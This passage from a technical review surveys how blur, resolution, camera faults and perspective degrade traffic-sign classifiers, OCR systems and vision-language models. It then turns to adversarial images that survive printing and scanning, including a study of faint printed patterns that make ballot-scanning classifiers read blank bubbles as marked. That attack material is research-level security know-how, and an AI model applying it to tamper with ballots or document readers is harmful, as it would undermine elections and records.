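The broadest results for modern networks come from TS-1M, a collection of sign images in 454 classes by Zhao and colleagues. About 293,000 of its 1,267,558 images are altered copies of the others. To test networks on poor images, the researchers selected signs smaller than 30×30 pixels in the original photograph.

The table compares six of the 19 networks tested. The last two columns weight every class equally, so a rare sign counts as much as a common one.

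| Network | All test images | Under 30×30 pixels | All test images, average by class | Under 30×30 pixels, average by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.3% | 93.1% | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA | 94.1% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 75.3% |
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 86.3% | 77.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 92.4% | 86.2% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| MAE | 91.6% | 83.3% | 87.0% | 75.9% |

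ResNet50 loses 4.9 points of accuracy on small signs, as its error rate rises from 7.4% to 12.3%. CLIP, which was pretrained on images paired with text, loses only 2.2 points. When every class counts equally, the losses grow to 8.6 points for ResNet50 and 5.0 for CLIP. Overall accuracy therefore understates the loss on uncommon signs, although some classes may have too few small images for their scores to be reliable.

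CLIP, MAE and the Vision Transformer share the same basic image-processing design and differ mainly in their earlier training. Their scores are within 4 points of each other on the full test set but spread over almost 10 points on small signs. All three received the same small images, which held enough information for much higher scores than MAE's, so MAE was limited more by what it had learned than by resolution. Zhao and colleagues caution that CLIP's training with text may not explain its whole advantage, because the networks also differed in their training data and in how the researchers adapted them to signs.

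The selection picks out low-resolution signs regardless of blur or noise, so it excludes a large sign even if it is badly smeared. The full test set includes the small signs, so the gap between small and large signs must be wider than the table shows. The two groups may also differ in their mix of countries and sign types, which could widen or narrow the gap for reasons unrelated to size.

The altered copies complicate the comparison further. About 40% of them have changes in geometry, 40% in brightness or colour, and 20% have added blur or noise. Zhao and colleagues kept each original in the same set as its own copies, but they included altered copies in both the training and test sets. The networks were therefore tested on the same kinds of alteration they were trained on, so the overall scores do not show how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of damage.

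Other recent tests do not include signs this small. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that Qwen models read signs in artificial street scenes about equally well at all distances up to 30 m. At 30 m, a 0.6 m sign still covers 33 pixels in the 60° camera.

### Faulty cameras and discarded images

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) simulated 13 camera failures, including breakage, ice and dirt, in 103 versions, using German, Belgian and Italian sign images. On clean images, the best single networks classified 96.0% to 99.7% of signs correctly, depending on the collection. Broken lenses, ice, noise and extreme brightness reduced accuracy the most. Uncorrected coloured fringes made almost no difference, and stripes across the image lowered the best network's accuracy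 on the German signs by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points.

AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks in the study, did best under several of the worst failures. The researchers used a tool that estimates which parts of an image most influence a network's answer. They found that AlexNet relied on features spread across the sign, while InceptionV3, the weakest network, relied on a few close together, which a single scratch can cover.

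The study also combined the answers from three frames of the same sign. On German signs, this restored accuracy to 100% under blur, condensation, dirt and dead pixels. It did not overcome ice, noise, broken lenses or extreme brightness. Extra frames help when a sign grows larger and clearer as the car approaches, but they don't help with a cracked lens because the crack appears in every frame.

The perfect score under blur was for an easier task than identifying individual signs. Atif and colleagues had merged the signs into nine broad categories based on shape, content and colour, so confusing two signs in the same category did not count as an error. Blur also mostly preserves broad patterns such as shape and colour.

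In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) asked whether sign recognition has become reliable. They added the effects of camera failures to images from two public collections and compared five remedies, including training on altered images and removing noise. Two of the remedies let the system decline to answer, either when the image looks damaged or when the classifier seems likely to be wrong. These two rejected a large share of the images that the classifier would have misread, but also some that it would have read correctly.

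Atif describes the same trade-off in a doctoral thesis. A failure detector makes the remaining answers more accurate, but the system sometimes gives no answer. In a moving car, a few discarded frames may not matter because the next one arrives within a fraction of a second. But if the lens is dirty, the system may discard every frame and never report the sign. A reliability figure for such a system means little without the share of signs for which it gives no answer.

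### Which signs are confused

Signs of the same family share an outline and colours and differ only in a small symbol or digit, which blur and distance erase first. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) reports that reading a 20 speed limit as 70 and a school crossing as a cycle crossing were frequent errors in experiments with networks such as AlexNet. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, but the first could lead a car to drive 50 km/h too fast, whereas both crossing signs call for caution.

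Training can also make a classifier confuse signs. A no-parking sign has one diagonal bar, and a no-stopping sign has two that cross. When Temel and colleagues added mirror images to the training set, the no-parking bar appeared in both directions, and one of their classifiers learned a pattern with crossed bars and confused the two signs more often. Across all seven classifiers, adding mirror images lowered average accuracy by 6.8%.

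The list of labels also determines how many confusions a test can find. Zhao and colleagues use separate labels for speed limits of 30 and 40, and for bans on left and right turns. A test with nine broad categories can miss confusions between such similar signs, which are the errors that low resolution makes most likely.

### How far the filters resemble real roads

Filters allow the same photograph of a sign to be tested with and without blur, so only the blur can explain a change in the classifier's answer. The drawback is that the filter acts on a finished photograph, after the light has reached the sensor.

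Darkening is the clearest example of how a filter differs from real conditions. The earlier pixel collected 1,000 photons, and its signal was about 32 times the noise. A filter that makes the picture 16 times darker divides the signal and the noise by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. In a scene that really is 16 times darker, the pixel collects about 63 photons, and the signal is only 8 times the noise. Normalisation restores the brightness in both cases, but it cannot restore the signal-to-noise ratio in the darker scene.

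Tests on real photographs support the suspicion that simulated darkness is too easy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divides GTSRB photographs into a dark group and a bright group. Ordinary classifiers for the ten most common signs were only about 50% accurate under the change in brightness. The two groups may differ in more than light, and these classifiers may have lacked the normalisation that protected the ones in CURE-TSR. The work describes the dark photographs as taken at night, but Temel and colleagues state that all the GTSRB photographs were taken in daytime, so the dark group may show shade or dusk.

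On a real road, several effects also occur together, and they can add more errors in combination than the sum of what each adds alone. The earlier formula for the lowest possible error, Q(c·√n/(2s)), shows why. If a 3 and an 8 differ by 20 steps in 8 pixels, with noise of 10 steps, the best possible classifier has an error rate of 0.2%. Blur that halves the contrast raises this to 8%, and so does doubling the noise. Together they raise it to 24%, while adding the two separate increases would give only about 15%.

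CURE-TSD applies one condition at a time, so it cannot measure the effect of such combinations. Temel and colleagues did combine rain with overexposure, but to study how the picture changed rather than to test the detectors.

*Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) cites a number plate reader tested on real photographs. Its accuracy was 99.2% on both tilted and rotated plates, but 90.4% on a set of especially difficult images. The paper concludes that the remaining errors occur mostly in images that combine a steep angle with poor quality.

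Accuracy fell much more steeply in a test with text on signs. In *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology* (2026), people carried cameras at different walking speeds while software read the signs. Average accuracy was 0.51 for signs facing the walker, 0.33 at 15° and 0.17 at 30°. Turning a sign by 30° narrows its image by only 13%, so lost pixels alone are unlikely to explain the two-thirds drop. Movement probably contributed, since accuracy also fell from 0.50 at the slowest speed to 0.17 at the fastest.

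Another weakness is that the severity levels were set by eye. Level 5 blur and level 5 rain have no known frequency on real roads, and different settings could change the ranking of effects. Some of the simulations are also crude. The shadows are regular vertical bars, and overexposure, the closest condition to sun glare, brightens the whole frame instead of the area around the sun. The 200,040 degraded test images in CURE-TSR come from only 3,334 originals, many of them frames of the same sign, so there are far fewer independent tests than images.

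Recordings from real roads avoid these problems, but researchers cannot control the conditions in them. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses drives in more than 60 countries to test a system that combines a camera with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. The system did worst in fog, where it missed 0.72% of signs. Detector A missed practically all signs in CURE-TSD's simulated haze. The newer system had a second sensor and probably met much lighter fog, so comparing the two results does not show how realistic the simulated haze is.

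The night results from these drives are less certain because the people who checked them also had trouble seeing distant signs. However, real signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car, so at night they stand out brightly against the background.

Rendering lets a tester combine effects and control each one separately. Sielemann and colleagues recorded the random settings used to render each of their artificial signs, so a tester can look for combinations that cause errors. However, their signs do not reflect headlights back to the car, so a night test would leave out the main reason real signs remain readable after dark.

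## Tests of text readers on photographed and degraded pages

A road sign classifier only has to choose a label for each sign, while a text reader has to identify as many as thousands of characters on a page and keep them in the right order. Poor images can cause errors in either the characters or their order. Vision-language models can also add text that the image does not show, because they rely partly on learned patterns of which words usually go together.

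### Single characters

The closest parallel to the sign tests uses handwritten Tamil characters. In *uTHCD-C*, Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026) used 90,950 images of 156 characters, each 64×64 pixels, written by 753 people. They trained nine image classifiers without any of the test corruptions, then applied ten corruptions at five levels. On clean images, the classifiers identified between 95.7% and 97.8% of characters correctly. The table gives accuracy over all five levels.

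| Corruption | Average of nine networks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise (random pixels turn black or white) | 12% | 6% | 23% |
| Defocus blur | 36% | 19% | 49% |
| Gaussian blur | 44% | 23% | 59% |
| Shot noise (from counting photons) | 52% | 1% | 94% |
| Gaussian noise | 67% | 1% | 97% |
| Coarse pixels | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 70% | 57% | 77% |
| Low contrast | 77% | 62% | 97% |
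| Elastic distortion | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Thinner strokes | 96% | 94% | 97% |

Noise caused the largest differences between the networks. With Gaussian noise of 30 steps on the 0–255 scale, the network ConvNeXt read 97.81% of characters, almost the same as on clean images. MnasNet, a small network for phones, fell from 97.11% to 0.66%, close to the 0.64% expected from random guessing among 156 characters. Since ConvNeXt could read the same noisy images, MnasNet was limited by what it had learned, as MAE was on small signs.

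However, ConvNeXt did worse than EfficientNet on some corruptions. It read 62% of low-contrast characters, while EfficientNet read 97%, and it also scored lower on both kinds of blur. A classifier's score on one corruption is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

The ranking in the table depends partly on the chosen settings. The strongest defocus spreads each point over a disc about 12 pixels wide, nearly a fifth of the image, so some of those characters may be unreadable to anyone. The high scores for thin strokes are less impressive than they look, because the program reduces each character to a skeleton one pixel wide and then thickens it, at the mildest level to about 9 pixels, which may be thicker than the original writing. Like the filters in CURE-TSR, all ten corruptions act on finished images.

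### Perspective and reading order

Perspective is harder to test step by step. A homography has eight independent settings, and trying ten values of each would take 100 million images per page. Nakada and Tanaka reduced the eight settings to two by using only the symmetrical trapezoids that they had found in most receipt photographs. One setting is the rotation angle θ. The other is the distortion ratio:

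r = length of the lower edge / length of the upper edge

The page keeps its height and area, so a page of width w₀ gets an upper edge of length 2w₀/(1 + r), where r is the ratio of the lower edge to the upper edge. At r = 4, the upper edge shrinks to 40% of w₀ and the lower edge grows to 160%. In the earlier example of an A4 page tilted by 30° under a phone, r is about 1.7, so the experiment included much stronger distortion than an ordinary tilt produces.

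Researchers applied every combination of 19 angles and nine ratios to ten nearly undistorted receipts, producing 1,710 images. They tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could extract the seller's name, the date, the list of items, and amounts such as the tax and the total.

The model still read the characters well. Scores for the seller's name stayed above 0.98 out of 1 at almost every setting, and the model read the digits of dates almost perfectly. It made more errors when matching each item or label to its amount. Scores fell at angles between upright and sideways, and those for the list of items fell most near −20° and 70°. A large distortion ratio lowered scores further at these angles.

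Rotation does this damage because receipts arrange information in rows. If a price is 6 cm to the right of its item, a rotation of 20° moves it up or down by 6 × sin 20° ≈ 2 cm relative to the item. With lines 4 mm apart, the price is then level with an item five lines away. When Nakada and Tanaka asked for the full text of such images, the model scattered item, quantity and price over several rows.

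At rotations of 0° and ±90°, distortion alone did little harm. Nakada and Tanaka conclude that software only needs to straighten a page and can skip the harder job of undoing perspective. They inferred this from images that had no rotation and did not run a correction program, which would sometimes misjudge the angle. The warped receipts also had no added blur or shadow.

### The same pages as files and as photographs

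The loss of accuracy from photographing pages is easiest to see when a test uses the same pages in both clean and photographed form. Version 1.5 of OmniDocBench, a common test of document readers, has 1,355 pages, including book pages, financial reports and notes. Its overall score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of text, formulas and tables.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, recaptured each of these pages under five conditions: scanning, bent or crumpled pages, photography from a screen, difficult light, and a tilted camera. The scores below for the original files come from Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*.

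| Reader | Original file | Scan | Bent paper | Screen photo | Difficult light | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 87.0 | 86.2 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 63.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 91.9 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| dots.ocr | 88.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.2 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
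| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.1 |

All six readers score within about 5 points of each other on the original files, but the gap between best and worst is 51 points when the camera is tilted. Scanning lowers scores by almost nothing. The scores of the two general-purpose models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly drop in any condition, and their small gains over the original files are probably due to chance.

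PP-StructureV3 first finds the blocks of text on a page and then reads each one. If it draws upright boxes on a tilted or bent page, a box can cut through some lines and include parts of others, so the later stages have to read damaged pieces. In *TeleOCR*, Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by flattening photographed pages with software before reading them. Flattening alone substantially improved two-stage readers. But DeepSeek-OCR, which reads the page in one pass, lost 24 points on tilted pages, while the two-stage PaddleOCR-VL lost 14. The staged design therefore can't be the whole explanation, and differences in training probably account for some of the rest.

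These figures don't cover serious blur, because Cui and colleagues retook any photograph that was too blurred to read. They also work for Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR-VL, and the newest version of that reader came first in their test, with 93.2.

Li and colleagues made a harsher test from the same pages, called Wild-OmniDocBench. They printed pages, folded, bent and crumpled them, and photographed them in dim, uneven or one-sided light. They also photographed pages displayed on monitors and phones, where moiré and reflections appear. Several effects can act on one photograph in Wild-OmniDocBench, whereas Real5-OmniDocBench mostly separates them. *HunyuanOCR Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier test of the same kind as Wild-OmniDocBench.

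The reader dots.ocr scored 88.4 on the original files, 86.4 on average in the five separate conditions, and 81.8 on Wild-OmniDocBench, according to Cai and colleagues. Its text error, roughly the share of characters that need correction, tripled from 4.8% on the files to 14.8%. Its formula score rose by almost 2 points. Crumpled paper is unlikely to have caused that rise, and the two papers may have scored formulas differently. If they did, the true overall loss could be larger. A newer system shows a similar gap, scoring 95.2 in the five separate conditions and 87.9 on Wild-OmniDocBench, according to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026).

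### Simulated damage and real capture

Another test in Cai and colleagues shows how well software filters predict the effect of a camera. PureDocBench has 1,475 pages, each in three versions: clean, degraded by software, and captured from paper or a screen. The first row below gives the average for all 17 readers in the comparison.

| Reader | Clean | Degraded by software | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
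| Average of 17 readers | 72.6 | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| TeleOCR | 86.9 | 77.5 | 70.9 |
| OvisOCR2 | 82.1 | 77.8 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |

On average, software degradation lowered scores by 4 points and real capture lowered them by 12. Qwen3-VL-8B's score barely changed with the software filters but fell 10 points on pages captured by camera. Stronger filters could close the gap between the averages, but they might not reproduce the ranking of readers on captured pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked tenth of 17 on the software-degraded pages and first on the captured ones, so a buyer who chose a reader for phone photographs by its score on filtered files would have missed the best one.

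Gemini's score was also 2 points higher on photographed pages than on clean ones. Photographing a page does not make its text easier to read, so something besides legibility must affect these scores, perhaps the way a model formats its output.

### Which conditions cause errors

Tests with one fixed set of pages cover little of the variety of documents in offices and shops. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CC-OCR v2*, tested 17 models on 7,093 samples, some from real document-processing systems. The tasks were to transcribe text, recover page structure, locate text, extract specific entries and answer questions.

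The researchers labelled every sample for ten factors. Four mainly describe how the image was produced: the imaging method, image quality, lighting and screen effects, and the geometry of the text. The other six cover language, lettering, two aspects of layout, natural interference such as stamps, and misleading additions.

The best model, Qwen3.7-Plus, averaged 76.6 out of 100 over the five tasks. Transcription was easier. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0 on it, though GPT-5.5 scored only 74.3. No model scored above 72.4 on receipts, while several scored above 85 on books.

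The researchers compared six leading models factor by factor. Blur and low resolution made images harder for most of them to read, and shadows also affected scores. Rotation, perspective and dense small print remained difficult. Scores depended comparatively little on whether an image was a photograph, a scan or a screenshot, which suggests that the quality of a photograph matters more than the use of a camera. Models left out or replaced large parts of the text on badly crumpled pages.

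The collection provides less evidence about the effects of image capture than its size suggests. Clear images make up 91.5% of it, leaving about 600 with any fault in image quality, and 82.5% have no lighting or screen problem. The comparisons for each factor are also unadjusted averages, so if many of the blurred images are receipts, their low scores partly reflect how hard receipts are to read. Peng and colleagues deliberately kept difficult cases and removed samples that even small models could solve, so the scores are probably lower than in everyday use.

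### Plausible text in place of unclear text

In CC-OCR v2, models given an unclear seal often produced convincing text that the seal did not contain. With rare scripts, some switched to unrelated English.

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called KIE-HVQA to measure this behaviour. It has 400 questions about documents such as identity cards, receipts and prescriptions. The researchers blurred or covered characters that belong to the answers. A correct answer includes every character a person could still read, even if partly hidden, and leaves a gap for each illegible one. The score averages the results for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer.

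GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 30.2 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.0. A much smaller model reached 58.1 after He and colleagues trained it to leave gaps. On standard tests without added damage, it did about as well as before the training, so the added caution had not made it read less.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. GPT-4o scored 22.8 on clear characters and 36.1 on unclear ones, whereas a test of reading ability alone would produce the opposite pattern. The score probably also depends on whether a model sorts characters into clear and unclear in the expected way, which the small model had practised. The published results also list the same scores in every column for two sizes of the Qwen model, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. The test still shows a gap in ordinary OCR scoring, which usually gives no credit for reporting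 that a character is unreadable.

A newer test, SceneFaith, separates ordinary misreadings from cases where a model substitutes a word that the scene suggests. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 pictures, each with a deliberate misspelling in a scene that suggests the usual word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. The model is instructed to return only the text inside a red outline. Its answer can be the exact text, the usual spelling or something else, and the rewriting rate is the share of answers with the usual spelling.

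All 15 models rewrote some words even in clear pictures, at rates from 8.5% to 58.5%. The researchers then tested four models at three blur levels, blurring only the marked text and leaving the rest of the picture sharp. Moderate blur raised the average rewriting rate from 26% to 37%. The first row of the table applies the earlier Gaussian blur formula to a stroke pattern that repeats five times over the height of the outlined box, for boxes at least 40 pixels high.

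| | Clear | Mild blur | Moderate blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast left in the stroke pattern | 100% | 89% | 64% | 17% |
| Rewriting: Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 10.5% | 18.4% | 54.7% |
| Rewriting: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 43.0% |
| Rewriting: GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 30.1% | 45.3% | 60.7% |
| Rewriting: Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4% | 47.3% | 51.5% | 59.7% |

Mild blur made little difference. At moderate blur, the stroke pattern keeps almost two thirds of its contrast, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote text twice as often. This suggests that models begin to guess while much of the visual evidence remains. Strong blur may make some words unreadable. Cheng and colleagues did not fully check how well people could read the blurred text, so the last column may mix bad guesses with reasonable ones.

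The researchers tested whether the scene causes the rewriting by painting everything outside the outline grey, leaving the pixels of the word itself unchanged. For GPT-5.2, the rewriting rate on clear text fell from 29.6% to 11.0%, and the share of exact answers rose from 67% to 84%. Cutting out the text and enlarging it where necessary reduced rewriting further, to 5.6%, and raised exact answers to 90%.

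The scene only partly explains the rewriting. Moderate blur still raised GPT-5.2's rewriting rate from 11.0% to 20.9% when the surroundings were grey, so knowledge of common spellings is enough to produce the error. Longer words offer more letters from which to guess the rest, and models rewrote 45% of words with ten or more letters, compared with 14% of those with four or five.

Extra reasoning did not help and may have done harm. The versions of two smaller Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering rewrote 38% and 44% of words, while the versions that answer directly rewrote 19% and 28%. In one case, the reasoning text contains the correct reading, "uher", followed by doubts about it, and ends with "usher". The largest Qwen model showed no such difference.

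### Why fluent errors escape notice

When a conventional recogniser fails on a blurred line, it tends to produce garbled text such as "1e0p@rd", which a spelling checker would flag and a person would spot at a glance. A correctly spelled word such as "leopard" passes both checks even if the sign has a different word, and the error can be found only by comparing the output with the image.

Checks on numbers have similar gaps. Software can catch a missing item or a wrong digit on a receipt by comparing the sum of the prices with the subtotal. But if a model swaps the prices of two items, as can happen on a rotated receipt, the sum stays the same. A wrong digit in a dose or an account number looks as plausible as the right one unless the number includes a check digit.

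Asking several models is of limited help because they share a bias toward familiar words and so tend to make the same mistakes. On the clear SceneFaith pictures, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical answers for 474 of the 781 words, and 18 of those answers were wrong. Most of the 18 gave a word's usual spelling instead of the one in the picture. When Cheng and colleagues required a fourth model to agree, they discarded 165 correct answers and none of the 18 wrong ones.

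That preference is useful when the image leaves real doubt and the text follows ordinary usage. For two candidate words A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | image) / P(B | image) = [P(image | A) / P(image | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first factor on the right is how much better A fits the pixels, and the second is how much more likely A is in that setting before anyone looks at the letters. Suppose "leopard" is 1,000 times as likely as "ieopard" on a zoo sign. If the letters are sharp and fit "ieopard" 10,000 times as well, the misspelling is 10 times as likely overall. If blur reduces that 10,000 to 100, "leopard" is 10 times as likely. Choosing "leopard" is then nearly always right on real signs, because they rarely contain the misspelling. Every SceneFaith picture contains a misspelling, so the rewriting rates measured on it are far higher than the rate of such errors on ordinary signs.

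Guessing likely words from context does harm when the text is unusual for a good reason. In a serial number, one digit is about as likely as another, so context doesn't help and the system has to rely on the pixels. Surnames, product codes and misspellings that matter as evidence must also be copied exactly. For these, a gap in the output is more useful than a likely word because it shows the user where to look.

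Surroundings can also encourage exact copying. Cheng and colleagues placed the same patch of text in two scenes, one that suggested the usual word and one that presented the text as an identifier. Across 150 such pairs and 11 models, the rewriting rate was 11% in the first scene and 7% in the second. Hiding the background can increase rewriting in some models: with plain grey surroundings, two Qwen models rewrote more than in either scene, in one case 37% of words.

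### Perception in the newest models

Current models also make visual mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested them with 2,876 short questions, including some about reading text, and found consistent weaknesses.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 errors that 24 models made on visual reasoning tasks and traced 53% to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were wrong inferences about things that a picture implies but does not show. The most common single fault was missing a decisive visual detail. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not measure how often a model misreads a blurred page. When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. If this also holds for text, a second model will often miss the same faint stroke as the first.

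## Adversarial images that are printed and captured again

The errors described so far were accidental, but an attacker can also cause errors on purpose by digitally altering an image. Researchers call the result an adversarial image. To use one against a system with its own camera or scanner, the attacker has to print or display it so that the system can capture it. This recapture changes the pixels again, so the attack may no longer work. In 2016, two groups studied how often such attacks still work, and their results seemed to contradict each other.

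### Two answers in 2016

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, used a small network that read 99% of handwritten digits correctly. They used software to roughly simulate the effect of scanning on 20,000 adversarial digits, all of which the network had misread. They chose the settings by printing and scanning an image and measuring the result, which was blurred by about one pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically.

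Half of the adversarial digits had changes of equal size across the image. The other half had larger changes in the pixels that affected the network most. The table shows the share of digits that the network read correctly.

| Change to the image | Clean digits | Adversarial, equal changes | Adversarial, unequal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise | 99% | 28% | 58% |
| Blur | 99% | 59% | 65% |
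| Shift by one pixel | 95% | 65% | 68% |
| Crop by one pixel and enlarge | 98% | 78% | 76% |
| All four together | 98% | 80% | 71% |
| Five crops, answers combined | 99% | 91% | 82% |
| Conversion to black and white | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Converting the images to pure black and white, a common step before text recognition, restored almost every digit. The original digits consist almost entirely of black and white pixels. If an attack darkens a white pixel from 255 to 204, it is still much closer to white than to black, so the conversion turns it back to 255. Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial images were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

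These particular images were easy to undo, though. For the equal changes, the attack had raised ε only until the network made its first error, so each image was changed just enough to be misread. A retrained version of the network read 57% of these digits correctly without any simulated scanning.

Kurakin and colleagues printed photographs of everyday things on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and passed the pictures to a standard image classifier. They took the photographs in normal indoor light, with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let their software undo the perspective and cut out each picture before classification. They discarded any photograph in which the software could not find all four codes, typically 3% to 6% of the images.

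They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that recapture undoes:

d = (images misread as files but read correctly as photographs) / (images misread as files)

Both counts include only pictures whose clean version the classifier labels correctly. The researchers compared three attacks. The fast attack changes the picture in one step. The iterative and least-likely attacks take many small steps, and the least-likely attack pushes the classifier towards the label it gives the lowest probability.

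| ε | Fast | Iterative | Least-likely | Fast, selected images | Iterative, selected images | Least-likely, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61% | 72% | 82% | 50% | 81% | 93% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 52% | 90% | 32% | 78% | 92% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 52% | 86% | 15% | 65% | 89% |
| 16/255 | 13% | 40% | 72% | 5% | 60% | 88% |

Stronger perturbations generally survived better, and the fast one-step attack survived best. The last three columns cover only selected images, whose files had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. Among these, the fast attack survived more often than among randomly chosen images, while the other two mostly survived less often. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step attacks get their high confidence from subtle combinations of pixel values, which photographing disrupts. Each rate for randomly chosen images is based on fewer than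 90 cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Recapture itself caused errors. Averaged over the experiments with random images, accuracy on clean images fell from 77% for the original files to 72% for photographs of the printouts. A fair measure of an attack's remaining effect is therefore the gap in accuracy between clean and adversarial photographs. At ε = 16/255, the classifier recognised 71% of clean photographs and 60% of those altered by the least-likely attack, which had fooled it on 99% of the files before printing. The fast attack left a much wider gap, with 80% of clean photographs recognised and 36% of altered ones.

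The two studies' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions. Graese and colleagues also ran their simulated scan on 15,000 adversarial photographs of objects, and a larger network classified 63% of them correctly. Their perturbations were as small as possible, so the closest comparison is Kurakin's fast attack at ε = 2/255, where recapture undid 61% of the adversarial images. Alignment explains part of the remaining difference. One-pixel shifts and crops were among the most effective changes in the simulation, while the QR codes let Kurakin and colleagues correct most misalignment before classification. Black-and-white conversion, which gave Graese and colleagues their strongest result, suits printed text but would ruin most photographs.

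### A printed word with the opposite meaning

A text reader is harder to attack than a digit classifier because the attacker usually wants a specific word, with every character right. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), Song and Shmatikov altered images of words so that Tesseract, a widely used open-source text reader, would output their opposites. The attack worked on files, including whole documents. Song and Shmatikov also show one success after printing and scanning, in which Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority".

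They measured the size of a perturbation δ by its L2 distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

For the printed word, this distance was 14.3, about five times the value for a comparable digital example, and the word looked visibly noisy. Such large changes create another problem for the attacker, because Tesseract rejects images whose quality it rates as too poor. It rejected one altered word with a distance of only 2.34, and in a test on 500 words the rejection rate rose with the size of the perturbation. A printed attack must therefore change the image enough to still work after scanning, but not so much that Tesseract rejects it.

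Another text reader, OCRopus, first converts each pixel to black or white. Song and Shmatikov found that this removed almost all of the perturbation, which supports Graese's result for digits.

A single printed word shows that the attack is possible, but one example is not enough to estimate a success rate. Rejecting noisy images also protects only the systems that do it. In CC-OCR v2, some models invented text for unclear seals that Tesseract might have refused to read.

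### Ballots through a laser printer and a scanner

Much larger experiments on printed marks come from research on ballots. In most of the United States, voters fill in bubbles on paper, and a machine decides whether each bubble is blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six classifiers for this task, none of which comes from a real voting machine. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 adjustable numbers, and the largest were two transformer networks, Twins and CaiT, with almost 57 million. The other three, SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns.

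The attacker in this study controls the printing of blank ballots. A faint pattern in an empty bubble makes the classifier classify it as marked, while the voter sees nothing unusual. The researchers printed their test bubbles on an office laser printer at 1,200 dots per inch and scanned them at 200. Software then aligned the sheets, corrected their tones and cropped each bubble to a 40×50-pixel image.

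Faint patterns print poorly because the printer cannot reproduce small changes in brightness exactly. At these two resolutions, each pixel covers 6 × 6 = 36 printer dots, and each dot is either black or bare paper. One extra black dot darkens the pixel by about 7 steps (255/36), so a change of 4 steps is less than one dot and a change of 16 steps is little more than two. Dithering can spread the difference over neighbouring pixels, but the printed pattern then differs from the calculated one.

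Even without an attack, printing and scanning made the bubbles darker and noisier, and accuracy on clean bubbles fell from over 99% to under 90%. Mahmood and colleagues put a denoiser in front of each classifier to repair the images. They trained this small network on 10,000 pairs of bubbles before and after printing, plus 10,000 unprinted bubbles that it was supposed to leave unchanged. It lightened the scans and smoothed out the printer's dots, but made them less sharp. The table shows accuracy on clean bubbles, half of them blank and half marked.

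| Classifier | Files | Printed and scanned | Printed, scanned and denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 93.7% | 80.6% | 92.4% |
| SimpleCNN | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| Twins | 100% | 85.5% | 100% |

The researchers then attacked 500 blank bubbles at several perturbation bounds. They judged changes of up to 8/255 imperceptible on a screen and up to 16/255 imperceptible on paper. The next table gives robust accuracy, where 1 means the classifier still labeled every bubble blank. All the printed bubbles went through the denoiser.

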